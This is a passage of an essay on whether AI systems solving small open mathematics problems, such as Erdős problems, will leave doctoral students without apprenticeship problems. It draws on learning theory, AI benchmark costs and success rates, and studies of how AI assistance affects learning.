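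This raised the limit on the moduli from x^(1/2 + 7/300) to x^(1/2 + 1/40), or from about x^0.523 to x^0.525. She could then lower the general bound on the length of intervals that contain m + 1 primes infinitely often, from a constant times e^(3.815m) to a constant times e^(3.8075m).

She posted the paper on 1 September 2023 and revised it that October and again in February 2025, by which time *Advances in Mathematics* had accepted it. The process took almost eighteen months. Students who go through it have to explain their ideas to people who haven't spent years on the problem and may not believe the proof.

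Stadlmann adapted this paper's estimates for the proof of the prime gap bound of 240. Axiom Math (2026), the start-up that announced 212, describes her advance as changing the shape of the region from which the sieve takes its weights, rather than simply enlarging it. To choose a useful shape, she had to know which moduli the estimates could handle. She had proved some of those estimates herself, so the earlier paper probably gave her this knowledge as well as a theorem to cite.

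The link from the 2022 paper is more speculative, because the 2026 paper doesn't cite it. The two papers share a technique, Harman's sieve, which Stadlmann built into her general method for bounded gaps, though the proof of 240 turned out not to need it. They may also share a way of thinking. In *Julia Stadlmann*, a college profile from her doctoral years, she explains that she likes to combine two approaches to the primes, one from complex analysis and one from sieve theory, because each can make up for the other's deficiencies. Her proof of 240 combines the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem and the newer estimates in much the same way. She may have acquired this habit from her first problem or already had it.

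Her relationship to other mathematicians also changed. Maynard suggested the mean square problem, but the 2026 acknowledgements credit nobody with suggesting the prime gap problem. They thank Maynard, Kannan Soundararajan, Kevin Ford and Jesse Thorner for support and conversations at different stages. She spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, where Soundararajan works, and the University of Illinois, where Ford and Thorner work, now lists her as a research assistant professor. By then she seems to have been choosing her own problems, and specialists in three departments were willing to discuss them with her.

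One successful career can show how incremental problems might train someone, but not how often they do. Students who get stuck on their first problem and leave mathematics don't produce a series of papers we can follow.

### Real work and guided work

Two theories of learning suggest that an incremental problem can teach what a course can't, but they differ on which feature of the problem matters.

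Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger argue in *Situated Learning* (1991) that people learn a trade by taking part in it, beginning with tasks that are real but peripheral. Apprentice tailors in Liberia, for example, start by sewing on buttons and hemming cuffs, and only later learn to cut the cloth. Their early work matters because a customer will wear the garment, but a bad hem does much less damage than a bad cut. Incremental problems in mathematics are similar. Others can use the student's result, and the field loses little if the student fails. A textbook exercise is also low-risk, but solving it adds nothing to what mathematicians know.

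However, peripheral work doesn't always teach apprentices much. Lave and Wenger also discuss apprentice butchers in supermarkets who wrapped meat where they couldn't watch the experienced cutters. They did real work but learned little of the trade. A doctoral student whose supervisor hands over a routine calculation and never discusses it may be in a similar position.

Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman argue in *Cognitive Apprenticeship* (1989) that a teacher of reading, writing or mathematics has to make the thinking visible, because an apprentice can watch a tailor cut cloth but can't watch someone decide which method to try next. The teacher works through a task aloud, coaches the student through a similar one, and gives support that is gradually withdrawn. The student explains their own reasoning, compares it with an expert's, and eventually sets their own problems. One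 of their main examples is Alan Schoenfeld's college course in mathematical problem solving, where students could bring him problems to attempt in front of the class and saw him take wrong turns and recover from them.

A doctoral supervisor gives the student temporary support by choosing the problem. The student can't yet judge which problem to work on, but takes over that choice for later problems. Stadlmann's path fits this pattern.

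Schoenfeld's students worked on problems that somebody had already solved. Collins, Brown and Newman's theory implies that a good supervisor could teach a lot of research thinking with such problems, which would make the loss of open ones less serious. Lave and Wenger's theory implies that the student also needs to do work that other mathematicians want done. Neither theory comes from studies of research mathematicians, so we can apply them to doctorates only by analogy.

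### Thurston on how understanding spreads

In his essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the topologist and Fields medallist William Thurston rejected the idea that mathematicians make progress by accumulating theorems. "What we are producing is human understanding", he wrote. The Kyoto University mathematician Collas quotes this passage at the start of his argument in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). He calls theorems and proofs the residue of mathematical work and understanding its product. Each person has to rebuild that understanding for themselves, even if they can copy the proof.

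Thurston thought that much of this rebuilding happens in conversation. A specialist can explain an idea to another in the same area in minutes, while a lecture on it takes an hour and a paper may take a reader days. Some of the knowledge in a subfield exists only in the people who work in it and in how they talk to each other. An open problem helps a beginner join these conversations by providing specific questions to ask and, before long, something to say that the specialists don't already know.

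Thurston also described how a field can lose its beginners. Early in his career, he quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years people were leaving the area, and he heard that mathematicians were advising students not to enter it because he was cleaning it out. He believed that good questions remained, but that his papers gave proofs in a form few people could absorb, and that other mathematicians wanted to understand the subject themselves more than they wanted his answers. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his thinking and left more for others to prove, and that area grew.

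This is one man's recollection, and other things may have drawn people away from foliations. But it is a precedent without AI for what Tao fears. One very fast solver was enough to make an area look finished to the people advising students. The damage also seems to depend partly on how the solver behaves, since the same solver had the opposite effect on another field.

### Studies of doctoral students

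Education researchers have studied mathematics doctorates directly, mostly on a small scale. Eirini Geraniou (2010) followed 24 doctoral students in mathematics and divided the degree into three stages, which she called adjustment, expertise and articulation. Students first get used to working without a set course, then master their topic, and finally write up and defend the thesis. Her data came mainly from the first two stages, and she focused mainly on what kept students motivated.

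Abbe Herzig (2002) interviewed students and faculty members in one American mathematics department, using Lave and Wenger's theory to examine why so many students leave before finishing. She argued that students need to take part in authentic mathematical activity to persist, and that the early years of courses and examinations gave them few chances to do so. This supports the idea that real problems help keep people in the field, but it doesn't establish whether those problems have to be incremental, or even unsolved.

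Neither study compared students who worked on open problems with similar students who spent the same time on something else. Testing the Mint column's premise would require that comparison, but it would be hard to make because supervisors fit problems to students and a thesis has to contain something new.

Individual cases show that a student can do poorly in examinations and still be good at research. The Cambridge student newspaper Varsity profiled Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate who failed his first-year examinations and obtained a lower second when he retook them. In November 2025 he began looking through Erdős's problems for "low-hanging-fruit" that an undergraduate might be able to solve. By early December he had solved one in number theory without AI and partly solved another, and Tao had congratulated him on the problems' discussion forum.

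A modest problem thus gave Barreto access to a research community that his marks would not have. It also gave him practice in choosing problems. He and a collaborator later used AI on another Erdős problem and announced the solution, but a forum user found that somebody had already solved it. Barreto was already reading research papers at seventeen, so he is hardly a typical beginner.

### Papers that teach little

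Mathematicians probably learn very little from writing some incremental papers. Several possible examples appeared in the weeks after Zhang's proof in May 2013. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014) recounts that replacing one crude estimate in Zhang's paper lowered the bound from 70 million to 63,374,611. A week later, Tim Trudgian lowered it to 59,874,594 in a short preprint, using a tweak that the same account calls "cheap". A few days after that, a blog post lowered it to 59,470,640, an improvement of less than one per cent.

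For his 3,500,000 shifts, Zhang used consecutive primes, starting after the 3,500,000th. Trudgian (2013), in *A poor man's improvement on Zhang's result*, observed that the list can start much earlier, after the 250,150th prime, because its primes only need to be larger than 3,500,000. No prime up to 3,500,000 then divides any of the shifts, so the remainder 0 is always missing. For a larger prime, there are too few shifts to cover all the remainders. Smaller primes lie closer together, so starting earlier makes the tuple narrower. Finding this requires a clear understanding of admissible tuples but no knowledge of Zhang's difficult estimates, so it would make a good exercise for a student's first week. As research it was soon out of date, and the paper records that others had lowered the bound to 4,802,222 by 3 June.

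*Bounded gaps between primes* (2014), an expository article with the same title as Stadlmann's paper, praises Polymath8 for sparing mathematicians what might have been "thousands of papers" with small improvements to the bound. On this view, many incremental problems waste effort, and mathematics is better off when someone deals with them all at once. Collas suggests that people write such papers anyway because publication counts became targets in mathematics, long before AI companies began chasing benchmarks. Researchers who need more publications have reason to prefer a quick, safe result to one that would teach them more.

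People solve some incremental problems only to fill a publication list, so it is fair to object to treating every incremental problem as training. If AI takes over those problems, beginners lose some publications but little of their education.

The size of an improvement doesn't show whether a problem is good training, however. Trudgian took ten million off Zhang's bound with one observation. Stadlmann needed a 43-page paper to raise an exponent by less than 0.002, and that paper supplied estimates for both her proof of 240 and OpenAI's proof of 186. A better test is whether the solver had to find out why the earlier result stopped where it did. The mean square problem was good training by that test, but shifting the start of a list of primes was not.

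### The functions of an apprenticeship problem

An apprenticeship problem can do several jobs for a beginner:

- It gives them a reason to learn a technique well enough to change it.
- It shows them where a method stops working, and why.
- It tests their guesses about what is difficult and what is worth trying.
- It accustoms them to long periods without success, on a problem that they have a fair chance of finishing.
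- It brings them into conversation with specialists, who have a reason to want the answer.
- It produces results and tools that they can build on in their next problem.
- It leaves a publication, which employers use as evidence of ability.

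## How many such problems can AI solve, and will they run out?

A young mathematician gets a publication and conversations with specialists out of a problem only if nobody has solved it yet. So it matters how many beginner-sized problems AI can solve, how much each attempt costs, and whether new problems appear as fast as old ones are solved. Much of the public evidence concerns problems posed by Paul Erdős, because one mathematician had collected them in one place.

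### The Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, launched a website for Erdős's problems in 2023. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 111 problems went from open to solved on the site between January 2024 and August 2025, some because somebody found or checked an old proof.

AI began to contribute that winter. Barreto, the Cambridge undergraduate who had solved one problem by hand, teamed up with Liam Price, who had left college without finishing. In December 2025 they started giving batches of problems to GPT-5.2. The model made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems sound easier. By 4 January 2026 they had a proof for problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

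*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the Erdős problems that AI solved that month as mostly low-hanging fruit. Problem 397 turned out to be a question from a 2012 test for selecting China's olympiad team. Problem 728 was open but minor, and known methods were enough to solve it. This makes the early solutions less impressive as research but more relevant to beginners, since a minor open question that known methods can settle is close to the kind of problem a supervisor looks for when choosing one for a beginner.

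Google DeepMind then used its Gemini model to screen 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five apparently new solutions and eight that already existed in the literature, while Quanta Magazine counts four and nine. The total of 13 out of 700 isn't a success rate, because it combines new solutions with existing ones, and nobody had checked that all 700 conjectures were open.

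In May, a second DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine statements belong to seven problems, and that the agent unambiguously resolved only four of those.

### Successes without a list of failures

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results by an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, on subjects from sphere packing to group theory. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000 in total, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) took the figure to mean under $2,000 for each problem. Either amount is small for results of this kind. Willison also pointed out that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had spent money on without solving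 them.

A much larger release followed on 6 October. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* introduces a broad range of results from an internal model. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reports that the release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, and that OpenAI estimates each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

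Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) give a shorter estimate. They write in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that a language model can produce a decent result, and sometimes an excellent one, within an hour and with little or no human help. They add in a footnote that one can't tell from the successes alone how many attempts failed or how much computing and guidance was needed. Caution is also needed because a model that produces some decent result in an hour may have had many problems to choose from, whereas a student has to solve a particular one.

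At the upper end of difficulty, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September, as De Toffoli and Duede recount in *After Math* (2026), and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI followed in November. No supervisor would give a beginner either problem. A system that can solve a famous problem with a company's full resources may still fail on a small one when someone runs it only once.

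### Tests that count the failures

In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) ran the test whose problems most resemble a supervisor's stock. They asked everyone in the mathematics department at ETH Zurich which open problems they would like to see an AI system attempt. Researchers elsewhere sent more, bringing the total to 30. In the *ProofCouncil* system, one copy of GPT-5.5 Pro writes a proof and another looks for gaps. The system returns the proof only if a fresh critic also accepts it.

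The researchers who supplied the problems reviewed 21 of the results. They judged five to be complete solutions and another two to be promising but not fully verified. Eight contained useful partial progress, four had no errors but made little progress, and two solved an easier problem than the one intended. No reviewer found a false proof among the outputs that claimed to solve the stated problem. An attempt cost about $213, or roughly $900 for each complete solution among the 21.

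It is hard to say how far this rate of about one in four applies to student problems. Nobody graded the problems by difficulty, and the researchers may have sent problems they thought would suit AI, or ones they were stuck on. Schmitt and colleagues also used feedback from early runs to improve the system. But newer models have since overtaken the one they used.

They also entered their system in First Proof, a challenge of ten questions from mathematicians' own research. The contributors had already found short proofs but had not published them, so each question was solvable. Many steps in a thesis are about this size. A technical fault stopped the system on one question, and it solved six of the other nine, up to minor revisions, at about $350 each. GPT-5.5 Pro, queried once per question, solved four of the same nine at about $12 each.

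Bloom and Adamczewski, who works at the research organisation Epoch AI, tested much harder problems. Bloom chose 68 conjectures for which a person's proof or disproof would be publishable in a high-level journal. Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove it in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, settled none.

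| Problems | System | Solved | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research questions with short unpublished proofs | GPT-5.5 Pro, one query | 4 of 9 | $12 |
| The same questions | ProofCouncil | 6 of 9 | $350 |
| Researchers' own open problems | ProofCouncil | 5 of 21, perhaps 7 | $213 |
| Hard and interesting Erdős conjectures | GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 68 | Up to $300 |

The success rate falls steeply as the problems get harder, even though the newest model was tested on the hardest set. None of these tests used problems that supervisors had assigned, but a typical first problem is surely closer to those in the upper rows than to those in the last. The Lean requirement also makes the last row look worse than it otherwise might, because the money can run out before a model finishes translating a correct argument into Lean.

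Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of solving one of the hard problems at about $10,000, based on a 3 per cent success rate and $300 an attempt. Their further attempts with larger budgets brought the number of solved conjectures to five, at a total cost of more than $220,000. GPT-6 Astra settled one conjecture in all six attempts, another in all four, and three more in only some attempts. None of the 172 completed attempts on 56 others succeeded.

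### Why small problems suit AI

The results AI has produced so far also suggest that beginners' problems are vulnerable. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an August essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, divides these results into two groups. Some are counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, and the others apply known techniques to problems where experts had not known or thought of using them. The essay argues that AI had not yet developed a substantial new theory. The larger results of the autumn may have weakened that claim, but even if it still held, it would do little to reassure beginners, because incremental problems rarely need a new theory.

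In one of OpenAI's ten August results, for example, its model proved that some groups are not sofic, meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate them in a certain way. This settled a long-standing question. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the key step combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. A mathematician who co-wrote the 2019 paper called the argument creative but elementary. Doctoral students also often find theorems by searching the literature for two results that fit together, and AI can search far more of it.

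AI has solved at least one problem that a researcher used to give to people who asked for open problems. The blog post *Even more on AI and math* describes two such questions, both in theoretical computer science, which its author posed publicly in 2015. Nobody solved them, though the author is unsure how hard others tried. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made only partial progress, but AI has since solved one of the two.

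### How an infinite supply can run short

Most problems at the frontier remain unsolved, as Tao pointed out at Caltech. For example, 63 of Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 conjectures are still open. But these problems don't suit beginners. A good apprenticeship problem is open, matters to somebody besides the student, and gives the student a fair chance of finishing it. A student has no fair chance of finishing the 63 open conjectures. An arbitrary calculation that nobody has done is open and within a student's reach, but nobody else wants the answer.

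We can think of the useful problems as lying between two limits of difficulty. The upper limit is the hardest problem a beginner can finish in a few years, and discovering harder problems doesn't raise it. The lower limit used to be what a specialist could solve in an afternoon, but AI raises it to whatever a model can solve for a few dollars. The problems Tao fears will become scarce are therefore only a small part of the infinite supply he described at Caltech, and that part can shrink while the total stays infinite.

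The number of open problems on Bloom's list has changed little, but the remaining ones are probably harder on average, because the easy ones tend to be solved first. At least 700 conjectures were marked as open when DeepMind screened the list, and 652 were in August 2026. The total had meanwhile grown from nearly 1,000 to 1,217, so new entries made up for many of the solutions. In a blog post quoted by Quanta Magazine, Bloom hoped that modern methods would clear up the obscure questions and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". Such a list is better for someone who wants to know the limits of mathematics but worse for a second-year doctoral student.

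However, no clear line separates the problems AI can solve from those it can't. In the ETH Zurich test, AI left most of the reviewed problems without a complete solution, and nobody could have predicted which ones. A supervisor can give a problem to a model to check whether it is safe to assign, but if the model solves it, the supervisor then has the solution to a problem meant for a student. Even if the model fails, that doesn't establish whether the next one will.

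### What uses problems up faster

Falling prices matter most, because they let anyone spend $12 on an obscure lemma just out of curiosity. At ProofCouncil's price and rate of complete solutions, attempting ten thousand problems would cost about $2 million and settle about 2,400. OpenAI has also offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models, so many of the people most likely to know of such problems can attempt them at no cost.

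Rumours do a different kind of damage. Tao says they can set off a large AI effort, and Adamczewski and Bloom's figures suggest why acting on them could save money. Someone who picks hard conjectures blindly should expect to spend about $10,000 for each solution, but the two conjectures that GPT-6 Astra settled every time cost between $47 and $271 per attempt. Most of the money therefore goes on problems that the AI fails to solve, and a hint that a particular problem is within reach could save nearly all of it. Such hints used to help colleagues and students in the same way.

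Lists also make problems easy targets. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that Erdős's questions had been scattered over more than 1,000 papers, and that AI companies realised they could use Bloom's collection as a benchmark. Most thesis problems are not on such a list but in a supervisor's notes or a remark at the end of a paper, and Schmitt and colleagues had to ask for theirs by email. This obscurity protects the problems for now, but only while supervisors keep them to themselves, which makes it harder for students without a well-connected supervisor to find a problem.

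Problems can also stop being useful before anyone solves them. Noga Alon of Princeton estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, but he has stopped trying because he sees no point now that AI solves them. If enough specialists feel that way about an area, a student working in it has fewer people to talk to and less reason to think that anyone wants the answer.

### What adds new ones

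AI proofs also raise new questions. OpenAI lists five papers that followed from its model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, Erdős's 1946 guess about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In one, Bloom and three others used related techniques to disprove the real-number version of another old conjecture, which says that a set of numbers must produce either many different sums or many different products. The original question, about whole numbers, remains open.

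Those five papers are by specialists, but an AI proof can also leave smaller questions. Erdős's first problem, from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property, but so does the set 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. In one of the additional attempts, GPT-6 Astra proved that the answer is no. For any fraction, however small, some sets have a largest member below that fraction of 2^n.

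The proof doesn't show how large n has to be, though Adamczewski and Bloom think a little more work could probably give an explicit value. Finding that value looks like an excellent first problem, because a student would have to understand the whole argument to find the step that loses the information. There is also a wide gap left to explore. Earlier mathematicians proved that the largest member can't fall below a constant times 2^n/√n, and nobody knows how close to that limit one can get.

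It would also be easy to give to a model. The question is precise, the method is available, and the authors have said that it is probably feasible, so new problems of this type may not last long. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a review of papers with substantive use of AI, found 717 records of named open problems, of which 103 were still open and 93 partly resolved. In 36 records, the problem was first posed in 2026. So people are still posing new problems, but AI is being used on some of them within months.

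The time people need to study the proofs also limits replenishment, since OpenAI's October release alone contained 722 manuscripts. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

### Problems that are hard to state or check

AI effort is uneven across mathematics. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* finds that its open problems are heavily concentrated in a few fields, and Quanta Magazine reports that language models handle number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, the subjects of most Erdős problems, better than other areas. Problems in these three areas can often be stated in a single sentence. In other fields, a student can take a year to set up the question, and Lean's mathematical library may not yet contain the definitions needed to state it in Lean. Questions whose meaning depends on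 unwritten context also seem harder for AI, judging by the two ETH Zurich problems that the system misread.

Some research has no fixed question. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the statements of the important lemmas in his work than to prove them. A student could begin with this kind of task, for instance by looking for the simplest case that the existing theory fails to explain. But this requires judgement that a beginner normally relies on a supervisor for.

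This protection is also weaker than it was. OpenAI's ten results included a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns operator algebras, and a theorem about quantum games. Neither subject is easy to enter. If beginners choose a field because AI is weak there, AI may have improved at it by the time they finish training.

### Harder problems for beginners

AI might also let young mathematicians solve harder problems. Until OpenAI's unit distance result in May, most new results on the Erdős problems came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, which surprised Bloom. With Tao, Lichtman and others, Barreto and Price co-authored a paper that settled problem 1196, about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Both are in their early twenties, one without a degree and the other still working towards his, and they would have had little chance of solving it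 by themselves.

Whether the problem was within their reach depends on whether reaching it means only obtaining a solution or also understanding it. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets from the models, and he relies on Barreto to find people who can. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and nearly completed a master's degree in mathematics, also got the ideas in many of his recent papers from a model, but he works through them until he can simplify and generalise them. He says his final proofs are easier to read than the model's. Other people on Bloom's site now invite him to work with them.

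The best problem for a beginner may be one that AI can partly solve. In the ETH Zurich test, AI made partial progress on eight problems and completely solved five others, and several researchers found that the output narrowed down where to look next. A student who starts from such output could finish a problem that would once have been too hard. But a later model may finish it first. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made partial progress on the questions from 2015, and AI has since solved one of them. A doctorate takes several years, so a student who chooses a problem because today's model can only partly solve it is relying on several later models also failing to finish it.

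## Can people still learn from a problem that a machine can solve?

Students have always learned mathematics mainly from solved problems. The people who set textbook exercises and questions for school mathematical olympiads already know the answers. So a doctoral student whose problem AI solves first loses the chance at a new result but might still learn just as much from working on it. If so, the Mint column is wrong to assume that a problem is of no use to a beginner once AI has solved it, and the number of small problems AI can solve matters much less.

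### The case for solved problems

The Oxford mathematician András Juhász defends a version of this view in *AI and Mathematics* (2026), an essay on Proofs and Prompts, a website where mathematicians write about AI. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but sees no reason to leave problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. He writes that when a language model produces a proof that people can read and check, they can study it and generalise its techniques.

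Juhász mainly argues against keeping AI away from certain problems, an idea Tao had raised in July partly for the sake of training. He asks us to imagine cancer researchers who could use AI to find a cure within weeks but insist that what really matters is running the experiments themselves and the understanding they gain. In his view, if the mathematical problems matter to the public, keeping AI away from them delays something valuable, and if they don't, it is hard to explain why anyone should pay mathematicians to work on them.

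This argument works better for famous problems than for beginners' problems. Hardly anyone outside a small specialty was waiting for Stadlmann's first result, the bound on the mean square of prime gaps, so the public lost little by letting a student find it. Paying for such work can make sense even if the answer is worth little, just as hospitals pay for trainee surgeons to practise on simulators. Juhász doesn't deny this. He calls education and the survival of the mathematical community important questions, but separate from whether to exclude AI from research.

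His point about readable proofs applies more directly to beginners. A supervisor could still set the mean square problem today by telling a student that mathematicians once got stuck at an exponent of 0.25 and asking for a smaller one. The student would run into the same obstacle as Peck and have to find a way round it. Afterwards the student could compare the attempt with Stadlmann's paper.

### What an open problem adds

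The student in this example would still miss some of what Stadlmann got from the problem, such as the experience of working without knowing whether a solution exists. Knowing that somebody has reached 0.23 is a strong hint, because it means an obstacle at 0.24 can be overcome. Stadlmann didn't have that hint and had to judge for herself whether to continue. A supervisor could hide the fact that a problem is solved, but only from a student who doesn't search the literature or ask a model.

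An open problem also has no answer to look up. Gireeja Ranade (2026), in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, a guest post on Tao's blog, argues that being unable to look up answers quickly forced students of her generation to challenge themselves, often with friends, and that they came to love it. As a teenager, she spent months and years on hard problems in a training programme for the International Mathematical Olympiad. She is now a professor of electrical engineering and computer science, and one of her students recently told her that, because models can now do everything from a prompt, "I don't feel like putting in any effort at all".

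Ranade learned to persist by working on olympiad problems, which have known solutions. It was enough that she couldn't easily get the answers. This partly supports the case for solved problems, since a supervisor can recreate that condition with any problem whose solution the student hasn't seen. But AI makes the condition harder to maintain, because a model can solve exercises that no answer book covers. AI therefore makes solved problems less useful as training while also using up open ones.

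Baptiste Serraille (2026), in *Rethinking Maths education*, describes the danger from a doctoral student's point of view. He regularly leaves a talk or finishes an article thinking he has understood it, then fails at the easiest application, so he sometimes prefers rough lecture notes with gaps in the proofs that he has to fill in himself. When he helped teach topology at ETH Zurich, he posted the solutions to each week's exercises a week later. His biggest fear is that students who get through their exercises with a language model will discover too late, or never, that they didn't understand the material.

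Finally, solving an open problem adds something to mathematics. In *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral researcher at the Indian Institute of Technology Dharwad, writes that he can enjoy discovering an idea for himself even when it is already known, but is happier when it seems to be absent from the literature. The few papers in which he used substantial AI assistance gave him far less happiness than struggling with a problem for months or suddenly finding a beautiful idea himself.

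Sadhukhan's account gives some support to both sides. If rediscovering a known idea is enjoyable, people may be willing to train on solved problems. But he considers himself a recreational mathematician in spirit, and he has seen colleagues whose ambitions depend much more on recognition and original contributions. He doesn't think it is enough to tell them simply to enjoy learning. He adds that beginners used to find small things to contribute because even the strongest mathematicians didn't have time to pursue every interesting question, and widely available AI may change that. He doesn't know how many young people AI will discourage and how many it will encourage to aim higher.

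### Practice with answers on demand

Several experiments have tested what people learn from problems that AI could solve for them. Researchers typically let one group practise with AI and another without it, then test both without AI.

In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran such an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025). About fifty classes each had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on exercises, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. Some classes practised with only their notes and textbooks. Others used GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT. The rest used GPT Tutor, which was given the correct solutions and the teachers' advice on common mistakes,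 and was instructed to give hints without giving away the answer.

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and GPT Tutor raised them by 127 per cent. But on the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17 per cent lower than students who had practised without AI, while the GPT Tutor students did about as well as that group. The students who had practised without AI averaged 32 out of 100 on the exam, so the 17 per cent drop is about 5 points, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations. That would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd.

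An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, examines why. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the students mainly used GPT Base as a crutch. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?" Although GPT Base answered this correctly only 51 per cent of the time, the students don't seem to have done worse in the exam because they learned wrong methods from it. Its faulty reasoning lowered practice scores on the problems it most often got wrong, but made no clear difference to exam scores on the same types of problem. The students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

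A more accurate model wouldn't fix this problem, and might make people more dependent on it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave adults recruited online a series of fraction problems. Some could use GPT-5, which had been given the correct solution to each problem. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed it without warning and set three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while the others solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

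That experiment probably exaggerated the loss, because it excluded people who couldn't solve basic fractions but missed those who passed by using the AI's answers. Liu and colleagues fixed this in a second experiment by testing everyone beforehand. Among the 585 people they analysed, the gap narrowed, with the AI group solving 71 per cent of problems and the others 77 per cent. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance, and people lost no pay by skipping. The evidence that AI reduces persistence is therefore weaker than the evidence that it reduces learning.

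In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning something new in order to complete a task, as doctoral students often do. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half could consult a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution. The AI group was not significantly faster, and on a quiz afterwards it scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (0.74 standard deviations). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and fixed them on their own.

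Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how people had used the assistant.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
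| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The table suggests that having AI produce the solution doesn't always prevent learning, though the groups are tiny and the best score comes from two people. The people in the first and last rows all let AI write their code, and those in the last row then worked to understand it.

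### University mathematics

*Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a mathematician's work, a test of an AI tutoring system for proofs in a discrete mathematics course at a large American university. The researchers randomly assigned 155 students to get access after either the first or the second midterm exam. The system included a chatbot that answered questions and was told to offer partial hints and ask questions back. A separate proof reviewer commented on particular passages of a proof the student had already written, but didn't allow conversation.

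While only one group had access, it scored 2.71 points higher on homework, or about 0.23 standard deviations, but its exam scores did not differ significantly. Students who used the chatbot more tended to do worse on the third midterm, even after allowing for their earlier results and their confidence in their own ability. Students who used the proof reviewer more did not show this pattern. In all 80 conversations that the researchers checked, the chatbot followed its instructions not to give answers, though some students kept pressing it for them.

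Chen and colleagues warn that struggling students may have turned to the chatbot more often. All the students were also free to use other AI tools for homework, which weakens the comparison between the groups. A student waiting for access could have asked ChatGPT instead, which would make any effect of the tutoring system harder to detect.

The best evidence on the effects of ordinary, unsupervised AI use comes from a much larger study. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.2 million learning sessions on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform owned by McGraw Hill, which employs four of the five authors. The study compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students have to solve by manipulating a plot on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word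 problems fell by 26.9 per cent relative to graph problems. Response times in supervised placement tests showed no such change.

The students also seem to have learned less. Relative to graph problems, the odds of answering a word problem correctly in a supervised test fell by 25 per cent. If 70 per cent of students had answered a question correctly before, about 64 per cent would do so afterwards. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 per cent, which is hard to explain without AI. But Rismanchian and colleagues couldn't observe who used AI, and the true fall in the supervised tests could plausibly be between 2 and 44 per cent. The material also goes no further than college algebra, which mathematics students usually learn before university.

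### Studies that find gains

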